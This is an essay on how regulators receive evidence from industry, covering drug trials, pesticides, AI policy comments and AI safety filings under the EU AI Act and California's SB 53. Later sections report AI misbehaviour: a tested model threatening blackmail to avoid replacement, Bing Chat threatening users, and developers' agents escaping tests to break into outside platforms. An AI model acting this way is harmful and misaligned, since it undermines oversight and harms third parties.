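Registration is the most direct answer to the problem of the 20 tests. Researchers record a study in a public or official register before they begin, so outsiders know that it exists. Medicine has the longest experience with this. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal literature. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Among the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that suggested success. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

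Registration may also lead researchers to report their results more honestly. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the U.S. government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Registration makes it harder for researchers to measure many outcomes and report only the best one. But ordinary treatment had also improved, which made a further benefit harder to find, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

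Since March 2021 the EU has required companies to notify EFSA of new pesticide safety studies before they start. It is too early to say how well this works, and the rule does not cover older studies. Mie and Rudén note that only four of the EU's 318 conventional pesticide ingredients had been first approved in the previous five years, so most of the evidence will predate the rule for a long time. They suggest checking company files against the lists of studies that inspectors of certified laboratories can already obtain. They also propose that regulators commission the tests and charge companies for them, which would also remove the sponsor's control over the design.

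A duty to report evidence of risk helps only if someone enforces it. Since the late 1970s, American chemical companies have had to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk. In the early 1990s, the agency offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their own files, and they handed over more than 10,000 overdue reports.

*The Devil they Knew*, a study of internal documents on the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, lists a 1970 laboratory report that described one of them, C8, as "highly toxic when inhaled". The report predates the duty to give the EPA such information, but DuPont later agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over its failure to report information about C8 to the agency. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million for keeping safety data on a diabetes drug from the FDA. Mie and Rudén knew of no comparable penalty for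 a pesticide company in the EU. Michaels and colleagues propose that parties to a rulemaking certify that they have submitted all relevant data, published or not. Such a requirement would have made it riskier to withhold the chromium report.

Evidence is mixed on how funding disclosure affects readers' judgment of a study. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the stated funder. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial, but they marked down strong trials as much as weak ones. In a larger experiment by John and colleagues (2019), only some of a medical journal's reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. The statements had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings. Readers may therefore discount good evidence or ignore the disclosure.

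How much disclosure reveals also depends on what sponsors are required to report. The British packaging submissions mostly left out the companies' ties to their sources. In the 16 Cities study, OSHA could not have learned from the funder's name who had designed the study and collected the data, so the study's critics want journals to require a description of the sponsor's role.

Nobody seems to have measured how often cross-examination exposes a problem. Myers's questions about the diaries show that it can, but he already knew the diaries existed. OSHA held 11 days of hearings on chromium, but opponents could not ask about a forthcoming report because they had never heard of it. Michaels and colleagues read the transcripts and found no mention of any forthcoming studies.

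## What AI companies and others cite when governments ask about AI rules

Much of what researchers know about tobacco and chemical companies' evidence comes from documents the companies never meant to publish. Comments on AI policy are mostly public from the start, so anyone can compare what each side cites. In November 2026 Tran and colleagues did this for 40 U.S. federal dockets.

They searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of official notices, for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. From these they chose 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led the agency to publish a response, such as guidance or a report. Many were requests for information, in which an agency asks for views without proposing a rule.

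The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments under two pages long because earlier work suggested that these rarely contain much substance. At least 8,327 of the dropped comments came from individuals. The researchers also removed near-identical letters, files without readable text, and reports attached to comments. That left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of them, more than any other group.

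The researchers then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had marked by hand. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations they had marked. These errors would distort the comparison only if the model did worse on some groups' comments than on others.

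Other software sorted the organisations by type. It gave the right industry code in 84 of 100 test cases, although a wrong code doesn't matter if it belongs to the same broad group as the right one. Of the 26,540 citations in the final count, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

### Citations at equal length

Long comments contain more citations, so a simple count would mostly show who writes the most. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression model to estimate how citations varied by type of commenter among comments of equal length. The model also accounted for organisations that commented several times and for differences between dockets. Each figure in the last column of the table is the model's estimate for businesses multiplied by that group's ratio.

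| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Margin of error | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | – | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

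The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance. According to the same model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business would have to write twice as much as a university to cite the same number of sources.

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. (Tran and colleagues give 8.16 in a figure and 7.84 in the text.) Civil society groups cited them 3.4 times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but 3.3 times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their associations.

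### Preprints and self-citation

About 42% of the citations to research were to *preprints*, papers that researchers post online before peer review. This share did not differ reliably between groups once the model accounted for differences between organisations. Of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited, 43.5% later passed peer review, and more of the recent ones may still do so.

New AI work usually appears as a preprint and may be out of date by the time a journal prints it. An official who used peer review to decide what to read first, as Montini and colleagues recommended after the Maryland smoking dispute, would therefore be wrong to leave all of these preprints until last.

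Of the 779 organisations, 55.8% cited their own work at least once. Thirty-eight of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or about 55 each. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The figures are totals, so an organisation that comments on many dockets will rank high even if it cites itself only a few times in each.

Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their table contradicts this. Of the research that businesses cited, 16% was their own, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses stood out mainly for citing their own preprints, which made up 64% of their self-citations, compared with 39% for universities. The 64% figure is based on only 117 self-citations.

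Self-citation can be reasonable, because a developer may be the only organisation that has run a particular test on its own model. But an official who sees ten sources in a comment should know if eight of them come from the organisation that wrote the comment.

### Information capture without citations

Tran and colleagues found that businesses did not cite more formal literature than others did. They saw "little support" in this for the idea that comments alone are a means to information capture, but their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion.

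Wagner's theory is about volume and complexity. The regression compares comments of equal length, so by design it removes differences in volume. It also measures complexity poorly, because a company can cite nothing in forty pages about how it trains its models, and an agency's staff would still have to read them all.

The theory also depends on an agency's legal duty to answer significant comments on a proposed rule. An agency that has only requested information has no such duty. Companies also have little to gain from building a record for a lawsuit when there is no rule to challenge. They might behave differently if a binding rule were at stake.

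More than half of the citations are to websites, but the content of those sites is unknown. AI developers publish much of their technical work on their own sites, so a link might lead to a long safety evaluation or to an advertisement. The researchers counted both as websites, although an agency might find a safety evaluation more useful than a journal article.

The averages also exclude attached reports, although such material made up most of the tobacco companies' pages in the British packaging dispute. Only 165 of the AI submissions had more than one attachment, so including the reports would probably not change the averages much, but a few huge attachments could still take up a lot of an agency's time.

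Counting trade associations separately from companies also affects the comparison, because the associations often represent the same companies. An AI developer can send a short letter with few references and leave most of the citations to its association. Combining the two groups would narrow the citation gap between industry and everyone else.

Even a perfect count of citations would not measure their quality. But the AI figures suggest that companies did not overwhelm agencies with references the way the tobacco industry's allies did in California.

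### The label "honest broker"

Tran and colleagues borrow two terms from Roger Pielke, who writes about science in policymaking. An *issue advocate* argues for a particular policy, which narrows the choice, while an *honest broker* sets out a wider range of options. They class businesses as issue advocates because they cited fewer sources and relied mostly on websites. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited every kind of source at two to three times the rate of businesses.

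But a campaign group can cite forty sources of every kind in support of a single ban. Tran and colleagues concede that they did not record which policies a comment supported and can measure only its capacity to broaden the evidence. By this measure, the critics of California's report on second-hand smoke, most of whom had tobacco industry ties, would have looked like honest brokers because they cited so many references.

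Commenters outside the AI industry also have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established groups whose economic interests AI may threaten. A university or lawyers' association that asks for strict rules may be right, but it isn't neutral. It would still count as independent, like the union in the silica dispute.

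A better test of the label would be to read the sentences around the citations and see how often each group mentions research that goes against its own position.

### Who answers, and what they ask for

Industry dominated the comments on the EPA's air-toxics rules, but it can make up a much smaller share of the responses to AI consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found this by comparing three consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, the United States about models that anyone can download, and Colombia about a national plan for ethical AI.

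| Who responded | Australia, 2023 (447 published) | United States, 2024 (326) | Colombia, 2024 (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and research groups | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profits | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Government and others | 4% | 1% | 12% |

Colombia's figures are not quite comparable, because respondents there gave the sector they worked in. A university teacher who answered as a private citizen would probably appear under universities.

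Aaronson and Moreno complain that officials gave little sign of using what people told them. They also complain that less than 1% of each population took part, but this is less serious because hardly any written consultation could reach 1%. In the United States, that would take more than three million comments.

In early 2025, the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. In *Whose Voice Counts?* (2026), Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues used software to identify the main topics in the responses and in the finished plan. Individuals were worried about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, such as security and development.

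That doesn't show that companies persuaded the government. The administration had already announced that the plan should sustain American "dominance" in AI and spare companies unnecessary burdens, so it could have written much the same plan without reading any comments.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to classify the full set. Technology companies mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation. Few of them argued for safety measures, though Anthropic did. Civil society groups put more weight on preventing harm, protecting civil liberties and settling copyright disputes.

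Carvão is a former IBM executive who invests in technology companies, and the paper had not been through formal review. Its broad "civil society" category includes trade associations and PepsiCo, so its findings about civil society are not directly comparable with those of Tran and colleagues.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in a 15-page submission, and that most of what the company said it needed to beat China amounted to lighter regulation. In a passage about foreign regulation, quoted in IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, Google wrote that governments should "generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) lists export controls and government use of AI among the industry's main requests.

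The claim that regulation would help China is a forecast, like the plastics industry's warnings about vinyl chloride. Nobody can check the forecast later unless the company making it says which rule would slow its work, by how much and by when.

Tech companies and civil society groups were sometimes close on the form of regulation. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, asked the government to keep developing "voluntary" standards for managing AI risks.

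### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Some opponents of new AI rules argue that governments do not yet have enough evidence to act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

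Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI companies, made a similar argument that year. He wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory or have not happened yet.

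Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with their systems, such as by banning a use. *Process* rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to assess risks and report serious incidents. Process rules produce evidence about AI, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them, even when it is a good reason to postpone a substantive rule.

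They list 15 such measures. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI. Some governments have since made more of the documents on the list compulsory.

The paper answers the objection that the paperwork would be a burden by saying that the leading developers had already promised to do some of the most demanding work. That is a fair reply for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a small company that has promised nothing. The paper also addresses the fear that the documents would lead to stricter rules later, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed.

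Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They quote Lofgren's letter alongside a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and ask readers to guess which is which. But large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, so asking for more was a way to stall. In 2024 the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties was mostly indirect, and someone with no stake could sincerely have wanted more. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who makes this argument as part of one camp.

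They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The group later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were.

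In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a fuller version in a journal, this time naming many of their ties to companies. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. These are mostly process rules, so the two groups now agree on a lot.

People still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts an AI system. If a disaster is rare but very severe, convincing evidence may come only after it has happened. But a restriction has drawbacks even if the disaster it was meant to prevent would never have happened. More documents from developers would help governments decide but could not settle the question, because people also disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

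Tran and colleagues think businesses cite so little evidence that they contradict the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. The mismatch is awkward, but a company can consistently say that whoever wants a new rule should supply the evidence for it. That defense is weaker when the company has relevant test results it has not published.

### Companies' influence on the research

Technology companies influence what research exists for commenters to cite. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology is harder for outsiders to study than most other industries, because the companies hold the data on how their products affect people. The companies' scientists usually need permission to publish.

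Most of the examples come from social media. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on dangers to children, partly by deleting evidence. Meta says any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing what the company deleted.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that research involving Meta used different statistical standards for benefits and harms. In a study of well-being, the company's researchers accepted a benefit if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. A study of the 2020 election found a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who stopped using the platform. Chance alone would produce such a result about 1.5% of the time. The researchers corrected this figure to 7.6% to account for the number of outcomes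 they had tested, and reported the result as not significant, although it would have passed the test used for well-being.

The correction was good practice. The study was a collaboration, so Meta may not have chosen the standard. The looser threshold in the well-being study is harder to defend. Someone who read only one of the papers would have no reason to notice the difference.

Companies can also affect academic research by funding it. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

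These ties do not show that the researchers changed their conclusions. But company money can bias a field even if no researcher changes their conclusions, as Holman and Bruner argued about drug research.

For a case closer to AI regulation, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who wrote a paper on the problems of language models. Google objected to the paper and, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, fired her after she refused to retract it. Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation.

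*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) applies the concern to AI policy as a whole. Tran and colleagues cite it for the view that companies can capture policy by influencing how people produce and frame evidence, and that the industry has a large advantage in the media. A study of citations in dockets would miss both kinds of influence.

AI developers have less control over outside research than social media companies in one respect, because anyone can question a released chatbot, while only Facebook can see everything that happens on Facebook. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. Many developers' terms of service also forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which is often how researchers test them.

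All of this is evidence that companies have the means to bias AI research, and it includes some examples of apparent bias, but it does not show how large the overall effect is. Measuring that would require the kind of comparison that Cochrane made for drugs. If most computer scientists have some tie to a large technology company, finding enough independent studies may be difficult.

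## What AI developers must file about safety, and how complete it is

A developer that comments on a proposed rule can leave out any test results it chooses. The European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose some of those results in a *safety filing*, a document on a model's risks and safeguards that the developer must publish or send to a regulator. The laws are fairly precise about who must file and when, but much vaguer about which tests the filing should cover.

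### Model reports in the European Union

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

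A code of practice supplies most of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office a *framework* describing its general method for judging and limiting severe risks. It also sends a *model report* on each new model, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market. The report describes the tests and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from sending only the most reassuring samples, but the company still chooses the test.

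The code also expects companies to use outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find a qualified one. The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies need to publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only where publication would help assess or reduce the risks. Officials must protect trade secrets in the unpublished material.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

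The AI Office soon used its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers.

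etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

### What California gets to see

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Two of the documents the law requires are public. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The developer can change the framework, but must publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved no third-party evaluators can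 meet that last requirement by saying so.

Developers also send two other kinds of filing to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from the state's public-records law. One summarises the risks of models the developer uses internally, and is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The other reports "critical safety incidents", and is normally due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information about these incidents.

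The California Legislature defined these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under this definition, a model could break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer.

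Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a redacted passage really contained a secret.

Omissions carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. Several violations could add up to more, but the penalty is small for the largest companies.

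### Who checks the California filings

A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and required companies only to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

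There is a reasonable case for starting this way. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a research group, argues that compulsory transparency is the right first step because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It would let companies design their own risk management if public bodies can check the results, and it says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives the filings.

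New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the filings. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual audits from 2028.

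In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors in California, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Developers do not have to commission an audit, but from 2029 anyone who audits a company's compliance with the state's AI laws must register, must not have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, and must not assess their own earlier work. The audit report must cover whether the company followed its own safety standards, what needs fixing, and what the auditor could not establish.

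Auditors can also apply for an official credential, and those who get it must report each year on funding that bears on their independence. Most regulators ask less of the experts who appear before them, but the requirement does not solve the problem that a company will usually choose and pay its own auditor. Companies have some reason to volunteer for an audit, since a court may consider it if someone sues over harm from a model.

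The audit system may become stricter. Newsom ordered state officials to recommend by 16 November whether auditors should work inside AI companies and verify their safety reports, and whether incident reporting should cover a loss of control. He also brought forward the opening of the register of auditors. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the deadline.

### An AI filing beside a medicine or pesticide dossier

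Before a company can sell a new medicine or pesticide, it must send the regulator a *dossier*, the full set of studies supporting its application.

| | Medicine (United States) | Pesticide | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The company, usually after talks with the FDA | Mostly the regulator, through a list of required studies | The developer |
| Who runs them | Hospitals and contractors working for the company | The company's own laboratories or its contractors | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
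| Protocol fixed in advance | Yes, and the FDA receives it before the trial | Yes, an official guideline and a written study plan | The AI Act calls for standardised protocols but does not set one |
| Raw data for the agency | Yes, usually for each patient | Yes, usually for each animal | Summaries in California; samples in the EU, with more on request |
| Duty to report failed tests | Yes | Yes | Partial; California requires summaries of assessments made under the developer's own framework |
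| Who re-analyses the results | FDA scientists | The agency's scientists | Nobody routinely, though the Commission can evaluate a model |

The most important difference from drug regulation is that an AI developer can release a model as soon as it has published its report, and officials may not read the report until later. A medicine stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a company that sends poor evidence delays its own product.

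Without a fixed protocol, developers also have more freedom than drug companies. A developer who dislikes a test result can change the instructions to the model and run the test again. Each version may be defensible, but a reader who sees only the last one cannot tell how many came before. Medicine adopted public registers of planned trials to address this problem, but neither the EU nor California keeps one for AI tests.

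Copying the pesticide system would have drawbacks, though. Guideline studies are easy to check but can miss the harm that matters. Toxicologists have also had decades to develop their guidelines, while tests of AI systems can become too easy within months. An official would learn little about a model released today from compulsory tests chosen in 2024. A better compromise would let developers choose their tests but make them register each one before running it.

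The dossier system also works less well in practice than the table suggests. Mie and Rudén could identify the nine pesticide studies missing from European files only because the companies had sent them to the EPA. As more governments require AI filings, somebody may be able to compare them across jurisdictions in the same way.

### Bad news on release day

AI companies are better than drug and pesticide makers at some kinds of disclosure. When they release a model, they commonly publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities, risks and safeguards that can be more than a hundred pages long. Some of these cards include findings that could create legal risk for the company.

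In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The card also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) disclosed that the company was treating the coding model as having "High" capability in biology, OpenAI's label for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm.

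A researcher who wants to criticise an AI developer's tests can often read about them on the day the model comes out. By comparison, the results of a drug trial may not appear in a public register until a year or more after the trial ends, and companies have fought for decades to keep pesticide studies confidential.

This candour deserves credit, but it is weak evidence that the cards are complete, because findings that make a model look both risky and impressive are easier to publish than findings that make it look unreliable. For example, a company that reports that its model is dangerously good at hacking also tells customers that the model is good at programming.

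### Scores for completeness

Several groups have graded what developers disclose, using public documents mostly from before SB 53 took effect. Their scores are therefore most useful as a baseline for judging the new laws.

The broadest assessment is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the leading developers were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

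The fall in scores probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers had added new questions and assessed several companies for the first time. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a careless process, and IBM's high score does not mean that its models are the safest.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside it is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified when it would pause development.

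A company that copied the best practice from every framework would still have scored only 52%. This is probably partly because the whole industry falls well short and partly because some of the criteria require things that nobody yet knows how to do. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but no comparable record exists of AI systems helping people build weapons. A company has less excuse for not saying when it would stop.

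The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a pause in AI development, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the rest around a D. Letter grades from a panel are more subjective than a checklist, and the institute has a clear stance on the industry. But both the index and the framework study found that even the best companies leave a lot out.

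*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, published by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues in November 2025, compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release. It graded how thoroughly each covered social effects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers who label data. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and had become less informative over time about bias and the environment. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

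Part of that gap arises because companies write release reports when they launch a product, while outside evaluators set out to study a particular effect. Outside evaluations are therefore likely to be more thorough on the effect they cover. This difference does not affect the finding that developers' own reports had got worse.

Outsiders also cannot fill every gap. They can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, what computing infrastructure was used or how much the labelling cost. Developers told the researchers in interviews that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. That is a good argument for compulsory filing, though SB 53 does not cover most of this information because it concerns catastrophes.

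### Allegations that companies broke the rules

Before the laws took effect, a developer that published a safety report late violated only a voluntary commitment. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaching commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, said it was keeping its commitments. California now requires large developers to publish a model's report by the time they deploy it.

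The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework required safeguards in case the model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

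OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the protections only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the report on the model.

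OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results, so an outsider can check little beyond the wording. The company may well have meant what it now says it meant. California's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its own document. Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

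The European allegations concern incident reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May, and claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later reported that the company did not file an incident report about RubyGems.

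OpenAI said publicly that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw. If that is right, there may have been nothing to report, since the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. But the company is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. Pesticide companies made a similar judgement when they decided that their undisclosed studies would not have mattered.

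The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that the AI Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that officials had sometimes learned of incidents from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. The Commission had by then sent further questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests.

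KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the European Commission received answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. Anthropic had earlier blamed a testing partner's faulty set-up, which gave its models real internet access when they should have been in a simulation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

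The AI Act exempts some research and testing before a product goes on sale. If a case were brought, the companies could argue that this exemption applies because the incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that Article 55 also covers risks from developing a model, and no court has decided the question.

### Behind the confidential filings

There are good reasons for confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, and a company may report an incident more frankly if its rivals cannot read the report. But outsiders then cannot judge the quality of the confidential filings.

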